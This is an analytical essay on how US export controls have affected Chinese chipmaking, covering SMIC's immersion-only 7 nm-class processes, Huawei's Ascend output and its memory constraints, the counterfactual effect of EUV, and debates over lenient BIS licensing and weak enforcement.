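Judged by density, SMIC's N+3 process, often called 5 nm, is a good 7 nm process. ASML's Lercel predicted in 2019 that 5 nm would be unworkable with immersion scanners, and N+3 neither confirms nor refutes that prediction. Its successor, N+4, would be a better test. Ahmad and Wagner sketch how SMIC could build N+4 without EUV and reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, level with TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020. They think each step is plausible alone, but that the steps together will take longer and cost more than the move from N+2 to N+3.

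### Yield and cost

SMIC doesn't publish yields for its advanced processes, and the available estimates are weak. The American Enterprise Institute paper puts SMIC's 5 nm process at 40 to 50% more expensive than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. Its source is a March 2025 news item that repeated someone else's projection, months before any N+3 chip was on sale. The 40 to 50% also can't be the extra cost of a working chip if the yield is 20%. If it is the extra cost of a wafer, and TSMC's yield is, say, 80%, then each working SMIC chip costs about six times as much as TSMC's.

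Yield depends heavily on die size. If defects land at random, yield is roughly e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die's area. Epoch AI assumes that a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip yields 70%, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, an 800 mm² die, close to the largest a scanner can print, would yield 12%. The 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 2025 AI chip would yield about 18%, and the 400 mm² dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, about 35%. Huawei probably shrank its dies for this reason. These estimates are sensitive to the assumed 70%. If the phone chip yields 50%, the 400 mm² die yields 13%. Designers can also use some faulty AI dies by switching off the damaged part.

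TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that SMIC's N+3 process won't be viable for data-centre processors because too few of their large dies would work. But Epoch AI believes that SMIC makes the Ascend 950's processor dies on N+3, and that one version of the chip was in mass production by the first quarter of 2026. Both could be right if "viable" means profitable in competition with chips made by TSMC. Huawei can't buy from TSMC, so it will accept lower yields than Nvidia would.

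### How many chips the scanners could make

Because little has been published about output, the American Enterprise Institute paper estimates capacity from the scanners China has bought. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and Chinese customers accounted for 70% of sales, or about 90 machines. A machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year makes 2.4 million passes (a pass is one exposure of one whole wafer), so 90 machines make about 217 million.

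A 7 nm wafer has a dozen critical layers. If the fab exposes each one four times, the wafer needs 48 passes on immersion scanners. Dividing 217 million passes by 48 gives 4.5 million wafers a year, and the paper says the machines could sustain "several million". It calls the 2.4 million passes a theoretical ceiling, but its final estimate seems to be only slightly below that ceiling.

Several things lower the result:

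- Scanners stop for maintenance, wait for wafers to arrive, and spend time on test wafers and on repeating bad exposures.
- Memory makers and 28 nm fabs buy immersion scanners too, and no public record shows how many of the 90 went to advanced logic lines.
- Some fabs may also run the less critical layers on immersion scanners. If all 80 or so steps use them, a wafer needs up to 116 passes (68 single exposures plus 48).
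- Many of the dies don't work.

The table below shows how much these matter. The middle and low columns use illustrative values because nobody outside the fabs knows the real ones. The last row assumes an AI chip with two 400 mm² dies, like the Ascend 950. About 143 such dies fit on a wafer.

| | Ceiling | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at full speed | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of the 90 machines in advanced logic fabs | 100% | 25% | 10% |
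| Immersion passes per wafer | 48 | 70 | 116 |
| Wafers a year | 4.5 million | 460,000 | 93,000 |
| Yield | 35% | 35% | 20% |
| AI chips a year | 113 million | 12 million | 1.3 million |

The ceiling is about 19 times Nvidia's entire output for 2026, so it isn't useful for estimating real production. The low column, equivalent to nine scanners running half the time with poor yields, still gives 1.3 million chips, more than the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The paper's narrower claim, that China's scanners can print the 1.6 million logic dies Huawei wants in 2026, therefore holds even under harsh assumptions.

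Yet Chinese firms are short of advanced capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls that capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Phones explain part of the shortage. At a 70% yield, a wafer gives a little over 300 Kirin dies, so every ten million phones use about 32,000 wafers, and Huawei sells tens of millions. The rest of the shortage is probably because fabs need other tools besides scanners. The number of scanners sets an upper limit on production, but a shortage of etching, deposition or inspection machines could keep production far below it.

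SMIC's accounts don't help much in estimating its output of advanced chips. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that the company was using 93.7% of its capacity, but that figure combines old and new processes. Revenue rose again to $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. The AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive named in that article were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which fabs generally make on older processes. A better sign of future volume is that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, which Ahmad and Wagner say the government told it to do.

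### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Epoch AI converts both companies' output into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

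What holds Huawei back most this year is memory. AI processors work best with stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is scarce in China. Epoch AI breaks the 1.5 million chips down by where their memory probably comes from:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can supply in quantity.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024, or smuggled in 2025.
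- 240,000 use Chinese HBM, mostly from CXMT.
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026.

About a third of the total therefore depends on foreign HBM. Many of the older processors in that group also contain TSMC-made dies, because Huawei had bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company. Those chips are weak evidence of what Chinese fabs can do. The smuggling figures are the least certain part of the estimate, because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

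Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, even though CXMT is growing quickly. Ahmad and Wagner found that CXMT memory in some of Huawei's 2025 phones had a density of about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, just over the 0.288 at which American rules treat DRAM as advanced. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT announced mass production of its next generation in September 2026. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. By then the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more than the memory shortage.

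### What the finished chips can do

Phone processors offer the best comparison, because anyone can buy and test them. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. It does worse on power efficiency. Apple's small, low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's largest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports the same weakness. Some of the gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing, since Huawei's largest core does about as much work per clock cycle as an Arm design from 2021.

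In autumn 2026 Huawei tried to get around SMIC's density limit by stacking two dies face to face in the Kirin 9050 Pro, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei claims 55% higher density at the same node and 66% lower power in the part of the chip that runs AI, according to Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*. The density figure counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one. On Huawei's own numbers, density rises from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, which is only 119 million per layer.

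The gains in speed and power also come from different settings. Epoch AI notes that the main processor saves 41% of its power when it runs more slowly and at a lower voltage, and gains 13% in peak speed only at full voltage. It is also unclear how much logic Huawei has stacked so far. A teardown described in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) shows a lower die that is mostly cache and input/output circuits.

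Even so, the chip seems to be a real improvement. The investment research firm Bernstein thinks it cuts Huawei's lag behind Apple from about four years to three, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Huawei puts it only in its most expensive phones, which may mean that few of the stacked chips work.

AI processors are further behind. The Ascend 950 peaks at 2 petaflops, or two thousand trillion operations per second, in the low-precision arithmetic that AI companies use to run models, while Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5. At a somewhat higher precision, the Ascend's peak is about half that of Nvidia's H100. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller. The better version of the Ascend has 4 terabytes per second and the B300 has 8. Some AI work depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic speed.

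Huawei compensates by wiring more chips together. One of its current systems links 384 processors, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans to link 8,192 by the end of 2026. Bigger systems need more power and better software to keep all the chips busy, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. In 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed training of a new model at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab.

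A data centre's computing capacity depends on both the number of chips and their performance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size in August 2026, but the world's largest AI data centre was already that big in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. By June 2025 the largest held about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that pace it would have passed a million by November 2026, more than twelve times Horinger's capacity.

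A two-year lag at one site is a rough measure, because it also depends on how many chips a company wants to keep in one place. Horinger runs on older Ascend chips, many of which probably contain TSMC dies, so it may make Chinese manufacturing look better than it is.

### The case that the controls have worked

Defenders of the controls judge them by the goal Jake Sullivan set in 2022, to keep as large a lead as possible, and think the record is good. McGuire, who helped develop the policy in government, told Congress in November 2025 that tool controls were the biggest single constraint on Chinese chipmaking. McGuire said that China was two generations behind in advanced logic in 2019 and three behind by 2025, or five at the most advanced node where it had all the capacity it needed. McGuire also said that the best Chinese AI chips had 20% of the processing power of the best American ones,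 and that the companies' own road maps implied 4% by the end of 2027. McGuire blamed gaps in the rules for the progress China had still made, and wanted to close them.

The count of generations is the weakest part of this argument because it depends on the date. SMIC started making 14 nm chips in 2019, when TSMC was at 7 nm, a gap of two generations if 10 nm counts as one. A year later TSMC was making 5 nm chips and the gap was three. By the end of 2022 SMIC had reached 7 nm and TSMC had just started 3 nm, which narrowed the gap to two. TSMC's move to 2 nm in late 2025 widened it to three again. The gap has moved between two and three generations without much of a trend. The five-generation figure is more informative because it shows that China's 7 nm production is still scarce.

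McGuire's figure of 20% for AI chips has held up. The Ascend 950 has 15% of the B300's performance, so the gap has widened as McGuire expected. The projection of 4% now looks too low. Nvidia's current generation, Rubin, delivers 35 petaflops, and the Ascend 950 has just under 6% of that. But Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960, and Ma's September report on the chip push says that one version will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early. The successor to Rubin has reportedly been delayed to 2028. If both companies keep to these schedules, Huawei will end 2027 at about 11% of the performance of Nvidia's best chip. The gap would still be large, though smaller than the 2026 gap measured against Rubin.

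Estimates of Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's depend on which chips they include. The Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire now works, published a claim that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. But if Huawei's output is close to 4% of Nvidia's, a hundredfold increase would take it far past Nvidia's. The claim makes sense only if it excludes chips with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. On that basis, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at nearly 200 times Huawei's, so a hundredfold increase would bring Huawei to about half of Nvidia's level.

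Overall, defenders of the controls are right that China is far behind in AI computing, and that the gap in volume is larger than the gap in technology. But McGuire's remark that Chinese chipmaking had "stalled in sophistication" was too strong, because N+3, a clear step up from N+2, was on sale within weeks of the hearing.

### What SMIC might have done with EUV

A comparison in years shows that SMIC was behind before the controls began, so none of this proves that the controls are the reason China is behind. The last row is a forecast based on Epoch AI's view that Huawei will probably use N+4 for an AI chip due in late 2028.

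| Level of process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| First 7 nm | 2018 | 2022 | 4 years |
| Improved 7 nm (N6 and N+3) | about 2020 | 2025 | about 5 years |
| 5 nm density (N5 and N+4) | 2020 | 2028? | about 8 years |

SMIC was four years behind in 2019, when it could still buy almost any tool it needed for 14 nm, so the controls can't explain that initial lag. They could explain why the lag has grown since then, and the timing fits. The lag stayed the same at 7 nm, which TSMC had first reached without EUV, and grows at 5 nm, where TSMC relied on EUV. But the largest jump in the lag hasn't happened yet. SMIC's advanced fabs also lost American etching, deposition and inspection tools over the same years, so the dates alone can't separate the effect of EUV from the effect of those other tools.

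SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6 are a more direct comparison, because they have nearly the same density but only TSMC could buy any equipment it wanted. TSMC uses EUV for some layers of N6, while SMIC has to do everything with immersion scanners and needs quadruple patterning for its finest wires. At this density, EUV would probably have given SMIC cheaper wafers and better yields, but would not have made its transistors much smaller. Ahmad and Wagner could not tell from their images which layers of the TSMC chip used EUV, so their evidence is more about the number of patterning steps than the light source.

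At 5 nm the difference would have been larger. TSMC took about two years to get from its first 7 nm process to 5 nm. At that pace, SMIC could have had a 5 nm process in 2024. SMIC would probably have been slower, because TSMC is the best in the world at developing new processes and had the best customers. Even Intel, which could buy EUV machines all along, didn't ship processors made with them until 2023, about four years after TSMC's first EUV process. If SMIC had needed twice as long as TSMC, it would have reached 5 nm in 2026. A reasonable guess is that the controls will have delayed SMIC's 5 nm process by two to four years, assuming that N+4 arrives in 2028.

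The drawbacks of working without EUV would grow after that. Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible N+5 process that would need power wiring on the back of the wafer and would reach only about 164 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC already makes chips with well over 200 million.

Allowing EUV sales to SMIC would not have removed all the controls, because the United States also cut Huawei off from TSMC in late 2020. Until then, Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and one of the first for 5 nm. TSMC made Huawei's Kirin 9000 phone chip on its 5 nm process in 2020. Three years later, SMIC made the successor on its 7 nm process, and Huawei had to drop one of the three AI cores, probably to save space. This is the clearest evidence that American controls made Chinese chips worse, because the same team designed both chips and only the manufacturer changed.

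However, the control responsible was the one that stopped Huawei from using TSMC, and it helped SMIC by giving it a large customer that needed advanced chips and couldn't get them made elsewhere. Without any controls, Huawei would probably have much better chips today, while SMIC might have had EUV machines but fewer orders to justify using them.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main reason Huawei makes so few AI chips in 2026. The shortage owes a lot to the American ban on selling HBM to China, which is a control on chips and not on chipmaking tools, and to CXMT's late start in making HBM. Selling EUV machines to SMIC would not have fixed the shortage.

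They would have closed only part of the performance gap. Nvidia's Rubin has 17.5 times the peak computing power of Huawei's Ascend 950. About a factor of two comes from denser transistors, and roughly another two from larger dies, which Huawei might also be able to use if its yields were better. The remaining factor of more than four comes from clock speed, power and chip design. A better process would improve clock speed and power, but Nvidia would still lead in design.

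## The view that lenient licensing supplied China's leading fabs

SMIC's 7 nm process relies heavily on etching, deposition and inspection tools, many of them American. Since December 2020, American toolmakers have needed a licence to sell SMIC anything, and one explanation for SMIC's progress is that the US government approved too many of these sales. Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School argued this in November 2023, calling SMIC's ability to make the chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro "a direct result of loose licensing".

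### Fuller's argument

Fuller reaches that conclusion in four steps:

1. After October 2022, BIS approved many licences for chipmaking tools, including some that its own technical limits should have led it to refuse.
2. SMIC ordered tools in the name of its older fabs when only its advanced Shanghai fab could plausibly use them.
3. Sales by the big American toolmakers in China fell for nearly three quarters after the October 2022 rules, then jumped in the third quarter of 2023.
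4. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro with a 7 nm chip from the Shanghai fab.

The evidence for the first step is an interview with one anonymous person, whom Fuller describes as close to American equipment makers. The interview took place on 5 September 2023, a week after the phone went on sale, according to the endnotes in the China Leadership Monitor. Someone close to the toolmakers had little obvious reason to exaggerate how easily they got licences, which makes the claim more believable, but Fuller cites no document or second witness for it. The article cites no source for the second step, the orders placed through older fabs.

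The other two steps are much better supported. Fuller takes the sales pattern from SemiAnalysis, and anyone can check it against the companies' accounts. Nobody disputes who made the Mate 60 chip. But these steps aren't about licences, so they don't show that BIS approved the tools in question.

### SMIC's split review policy

Public evidence of lenient licensing is stronger for an earlier period. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List on 18 December 2020. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) required a licence for every item under US jurisdiction, but set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology. BIS would judge all other items case by case. It applied a presumption of denial for all items to 60 of the 77 companies and people it listed that day.

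The word "uniquely" made the stricter part very narrow, because SMIC could build much of a 7 nm line from tools that also make older chips. EUV machines clearly met the description, but the Dutch were already withholding them. The law firm Hughes Hubbard noted in *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* that BIS had not said which other items counted. Within days, Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio warned the Commerce Department that the wording might restrict SMIC very little.

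Commerce officials defended the 10 nm limit on a press call, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). They said SMIC mostly made older chips, so the limit was a "forward-looking technology redline". One official said that to reach production at 10 nm and below, SMIC "certainly would need a U.S. tool". That may well have been true, but the policy would stop SMIC only if the company needed an American tool that had no use at 14 nm or above.

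The split was still in place in 2024, when McCaul (2024) complained in *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* that only SMIC South, which runs the most advanced production line, faced a presumption of denial. The rest of the group faced few restrictions, even though one of its other buildings was connected to SMIC South by a wafer bridge, which moves wafers between fabs. BIS could therefore refuse a tool for one building and approve it for another connected to it. BIS tried to close this gap with its December 2024 guidance on connected buildings.

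This makes Fuller's second step plausible, because the policy gave SMIC a good reason to order through its older fabs. It doesn't show how often SMIC did so.

### What BIS approved

The only detailed official licensing figures on SMIC cover just over five months, from 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021 (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC*, 2021). The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release them in October 2021, and Freifeld and Alper reported the totals for Reuters in *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* (2021). SMIC joined the Entity List partway through that period, so most of the licences to supply it probably date from the last four months.

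Later releases are less specific. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* covers early 2022 and doesn't name the buyers. VnExpress' *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* gives the number of licences for that period. Shepardson, for Reuters, gives an approval rate for all applications involving China in the 2022 budget year, whether or not the buyer was on the Entity List. Reuters' *Biden has cancelled eight Huawei licences in 2024, document shows* (2024) has the longest series, from 2018 to 2023.

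| Period | Buyers | Approved | Outcome of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2020 to Apr 2021 | Huawei | 113 licences, $61 billion | 69% approved |
| Nov 2020 to Apr 2021 | SMIC | 188 licences, nearly $42 billion | More than 90% approved |
| Jan to Mar 2022 | Chinese companies on the Entity List | 192 licences, more than $23 billion | 8% denied |
| Oct 2021 to Sept 2022 | All of China | Not given | 69.9% approved |
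| 2018 to 2023 | Chinese companies on the Entity List | $335 billion | 38% approved, by value |

McCaul says BIS denied fewer than 1% of the SMIC applications. The 188 approvals made up more than 90% of the total, so that means two denials at most. BIS presumably returned the remaining applications without a decision, a common outcome that counts as neither approval nor denial.

Of the 188 SMIC licences, 121 were for non-sensitive goods, meaning goods that needed a licence only because SMIC was on the list. Defenders of BIS stress this figure, but the category could include tools that SMIC could use at 7 nm, because before October 2022 American companies could sell many chipmaking tools to an unlisted Chinese fab without a licence. The other 67 licences covered goods the United States already controlled. Without a list of the items, nobody outside government can say how many of the 188 licences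 helped the Shanghai fab.

BIS has been slow to supply one. *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (McCaul, 2023) lists a March 2021 request for all licence decisions under SMIC's listing, marked "No Response". In 2025, though, the House Select Committee on the CCP established that BIS had licensed chipmaking tools to SMIC after listing it, and called the policy "permissive". This finding confirms part of Fuller's case without relying on an anonymous source, but the committee didn't say which fab received the tools.

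### Why approved value is not goods shipped

A licence sets an upper limit on what a company may sell. Suppliers can apply years ahead and without an order, so they have good reason to request more than they expect to ship. Two toolmakers competing for the same order can each get a licence for its full value, though only one will make the sale. The Commerce Department told Freifeld and Alper that exporters use only about half of all licences, and later added that they don't fully use many of the others.

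The $42 billion approved for SMIC does not measure deliveries. All Chinese chipmakers together bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. SMIC alone can't have received more than that from American suppliers under a few months of approvals. The $42 billion is also more than three years of SMIC's revenue at its 2026 rate.

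Dollar totals can also make licensing look stricter than it was. Between 2018 and 2023, companies applied to sell $880 billion of goods to Chinese buyers on the Entity List, and BIS denied, revoked or returned licences worth $545 billion of that, according to Mobile World Live's *US revoked 8 licences for sales to Huawei*. But the rejected sums are probably as inflated as the approved ones. A few very large applications may dominate the totals, since 2021 alone accounts for $222 billion of the approvals, or two thirds. A $5 million inspection tool that a fab can't replace would barely affect them.

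### The House review and the defence of case-by-case approval

McCaul became chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2023 and ordered a 90-day review of BIS. According to the committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), the review concluded that BIS approved virtually all licences for controlled technology to China, put commerce before security and routinely ignored the other departments that review applications. It recommended a policy of denial for every item that the United States controls for national security reasons.

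"Virtually all" doesn't fit an approval rate of 69.9%, even allowing for the different years and categories. The review's point that approval rates leave out exports that needed no licence is better supported. *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach* (McClafferty and Mince, 2023), a law firm's summary for clients, reports the review's finding that nearly all controlled goods exported to China in 2020 were shipped without a licence. Chipmaking tools were among the goods that could be exported this way, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*.

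The charge that BIS ignored other departments is hard to check. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a formal procedure in which the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review applications alongside Commerce, and disagreements can go up through a series of committees to the president. But the committee that made the charge was complaining about how BIS treats the other departments' objections in practice.

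The Commerce Department's inspector general examined 76 of the 17,801 China licences that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022 and found none that broke the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. If the sample was random, up to about 4% of the licences, or roughly 700, could still have been improper. The audit period ended a week before the October 2022 rules, so the audit can't be used to test Fuller's claim that BIS disregarded them. For the earlier years, it suggests that officials were following the rules and that any leniency towards SMIC was in the policy itself.

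In its defence, BIS argues that exporters mostly apply when they expect to succeed, so a high approval rate doesn't mean that it would approve any application. The law firm Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* made the same point about the 2021 figures. BIS also said that the approvals from early 2022 mainly covered low-technology goods. Its approvals for Huawei included exercise equipment and office furniture. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, told Congress that approvals were "not loopholes", and that applications involving China took 77 days on average, compared with about 40 for all applications.

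With the case-by-case policy, the United States wanted to keep SMIC from making advanced chips while still selling it ordinary equipment. A former Trump administration official told Freifeld and Alper in 2021 that the policy had achieved this. That was reasonable to believe at the time, but SMIC's 7 nm chip, which came to light the following year, showed that the policy had not stopped the company at 10 nm, although it had preserved the sales.

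The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) described the Entity List as a backstop that let it control lower-level technology for particular companies, while country-wide rules covered the most sensitive goods. The number of Chinese names on the list rose from 218 in 2018 to 787 at the end of 2023. This count is a poor measure of how strict BIS was, since SMIC was one of the names. The Congressional Research Service (2022) observed that narrow thresholds, partial listings and case-by-case approval appeared to ease exports to listed companies.

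In 2026, industry is complaining that licensing has become too slow. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) cites BIS figures showing that average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, while the number of applications processed fell by nearly 20%. The council argues that delays let Chinese and other foreign companies replace American products with their own. The council represents exporters, and its figures cover all kinds of goods. A slow system can also still approve most applications. But the figures suggest that Fuller's description of 2023 may no longer fit, at least for companies that can't wait.

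### Whether the licences came in time

The most damaging objection to Fuller's argument is that SMIC had made a 7 nm chip before the October 2022 rules. TechInsights identified the chip earlier that year. Licences that BIS granted under the rules could therefore, at most, have helped SMIC make more chips or improve the process.

The surge in sales came too late even for the Mate 60, which Huawei launched on 29 August 2023. Wafers take months to process, so SMIC must have started making the chips for the first phones by that spring, using tools it had already installed and tested rather than equipment that arrived between July and September.

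| When American tools reached SMIC | What the supplier needed | Could they have made the first Mate 60 chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2020 | No licence for most tools | Yes |
| December 2020 to October 2022 | A licence, with case-by-case review for most tools | Yes |
| October 2022 to June 2023 | A licence, with a presumption of denial for advanced production | A few, if SMIC installed them quickly |
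| July to September 2023 | The same | No |

Fuller's conclusion is more plausible for the nearly two years before October 2022, when BIS had a lenient policy. It approved more than nine in ten applications over the months for which figures exist, and the tools would have arrived in time. But SMIC may not have depended on those licences. In January 2021 the law firm Dorsey's *US Govt Sanctions Chinese and Russian Entities* (2021) warned that SMIC might already own much of the technology BIS meant to withhold. No public source distinguishes the American tools that SMIC bought freely before its listing from those it bought under licence afterwards.

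McCaul's 2024 letter has a similar gap, since older purchases could also explain some of SMIC South's progress. McCaul argued that SMIC South would lack the American tools and parts it needed if everyone had strictly followed the licences, so its progress must mean that BIS approved too much, that SMIC broke the terms, or both. Xie (2023), in *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*, reported that the House committee had earlier called the Mate 60 chip a likely export violation. If SMIC obtained its tools illegally, enforcement failed, and stricter licensing would not necessarily have prevented that.

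Many of the tools that SMIC needed also came from outside the American licensing system. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) treats China's several hundred DUV machines as the main factor, and ASML could sell the immersion scanners among them without a US licence until late 2023. The October 2022 rule was meant to cover American-controlled scanners that could print features of 45 nm or less, but it required exporters to calculate resolution with a k1 of 0.35. This gives 50 nm for an immersion scanner (0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35), so the rule did not cover these machines, although they can print 38 nm features. Fuller's anonymous source claimed that industry insiders had deliberately written some limits for etching tools so that no existing machine met them. The lithography error itself does not show whether it was deliberate or accidental.

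### The buying surge of 2023

Even if the tools arrived too late for the Mate 60, the surge could still show that BIS had become generous, and the equipment would have helped SMIC expand later. Fuller thinks suppliers needed time to learn how to get licences under the new rules, and the timing fits that explanation. A company that applied in November 2022 and waited the average 77 days would have had its answer in late January. With a few months to build and ship the machine, it could have booked the sale that summer.

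The surge is also consistent with a rush to buy before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect. Buyers had months of notice, and the Dutch rules did not fully apply until the start of 2024. In the United States, by contrast, GAO reports that BIS put its main chip rules into effect before collecting public comments, partly to prevent stockpiling.

Fuller accepts that this explains some of the spike, but points out that Applied Materials and Lam Research also sold much more, though the new allied rules didn't apply to them. The point is fair but weaker than it seems, because a fab that orders scanners early also needs etching and deposition tools to use with them. Chinese buyers also had reason to expect tighter American rules. The Commerce Secretary promised changes in September, and BIS published them in October. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025)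 notes that such signals give Chinese firms a chance to stockpile.

Many American sales to China needed no licence. An unlisted fab making older chips could buy a wide range of tools without one, and until December 2024 American companies could supply some equipment to listed fabs from factories abroad. The toolmakers report sales by country, so their accounts can't show how much of the jump BIS licensed. Licence decisions for those months, sorted by fab and type of tool, would settle the question.

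### YMTC as a comparison

If lenient licensing explains SMIC's progress, a company that BIS treated strictly should have done worse. Fuller's example is the NAND maker YMTC, which BIS listed in December 2022. Fuller reports that the Commerce Department was much stricter with YMTC than with SMIC or the DRAM maker CXMT, and thinks the listing was the most likely reason. SMIC was also on the list, so the listing alone can't explain the difference. The review policies BIS attached to the two listings are a more likely cause.

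YMTC should have been vulnerable to American export controls. In 2021 it bought 46% of its etching equipment from Lam and 11.3% from Applied Materials, so American firms supplied more than half. Three Chinese firms supplied 20.7% of its etching equipment, and Chinese firms supplied only 10.1% of its deposition equipment. NAND makers add storage capacity by stacking more layers of memory cells, and each generation needs more deposition and deeper etching. In 2023 Fuller expected continued strict licensing to stall China's progress in NAND.

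That forecast was wrong, at least for the technology. Just before the listing, TechInsights found 232-layer YMTC memory in a retail drive, among the highest layer counts then on sale. In early 2025 it found a YMTC chip with about 270 layers. SK Hynix had by then begun producing 321-layer memory, so YMTC was somewhat behind the leader but had clearly kept advancing. The effect on output is harder to judge. YMTC went on expanding and set up a company for a third phase of its Wuhan site in 2025, but no public figures show how much more it would have produced with free access to American tools, and a slump in memory prices in 2023 would have discouraged expansion anyway.

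YMTC's experience counts against the idea that refusing American licences would have been enough to stop SMIC, but it is an imperfect test because YMTC had bought American tools for years before its listing and could go on buying from Japan and the Netherlands. According to The Standard's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies*, YMTC and SMIC were both among the top 30 customers of all five big toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. That period includes most of a year before YMTC's listing, so the ranking doesn't show that American companies kept selling to YMTC afterwards.

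The two companies also make different products. NAND doesn't need the newest immersion scanners, so a NAND maker that loses American suppliers mainly has to replace etching and deposition tools, which Chinese companies were already selling. SMIC has to align several exposures to within a few nanometres, which requires inspection and measuring machines. In 2023, Chinese companies made these machines only for simple jobs. Strict licensing might therefore have hurt SMIC more than it hurt YMTC, even though YMTC bought so much from American firms.

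CXMT had the easiest access of the three. According to the Congressional Research Service, it was still off the Entity List in September 2025 and could buy American tools. The Service also cites reports that CXMT recalculated its chips' features to fall below the October 2022 limits. CXMT too has moved to more advanced memory since then. All three companies have improved their technology since 2022 under quite different treatment, so licensing, if it made a difference, probably affected how fast they advanced and how much it cost them.

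## The view that weak enforcement let restricted fabs keep buying

BIS licences account for only some of the American tools that reached China's leading chipmakers. Companies on the Entity List, and others closely tied to them, also bought tools without a licence, which critics often blame on weak enforcement. Most of these sales seem to have been legal, because the buyer was not on the list or the machine came from a factory outside the United States, but others broke the law. Hiring more investigators could help stop only the illegal sales.

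### Sister companies that were not on the list

An Entity List entry covers the company it names. Until September 2025 it did not automatically cover that company's subsidiaries, let alone a separate company with the same owner. If a listed chipmaker set up a new company to build a 28 nm fab across the road, a toolmaker could sell the new company any machine outside the country-wide controls without a licence, unless the toolmaker knew that the machine was really for the listed fab or for advanced chips.

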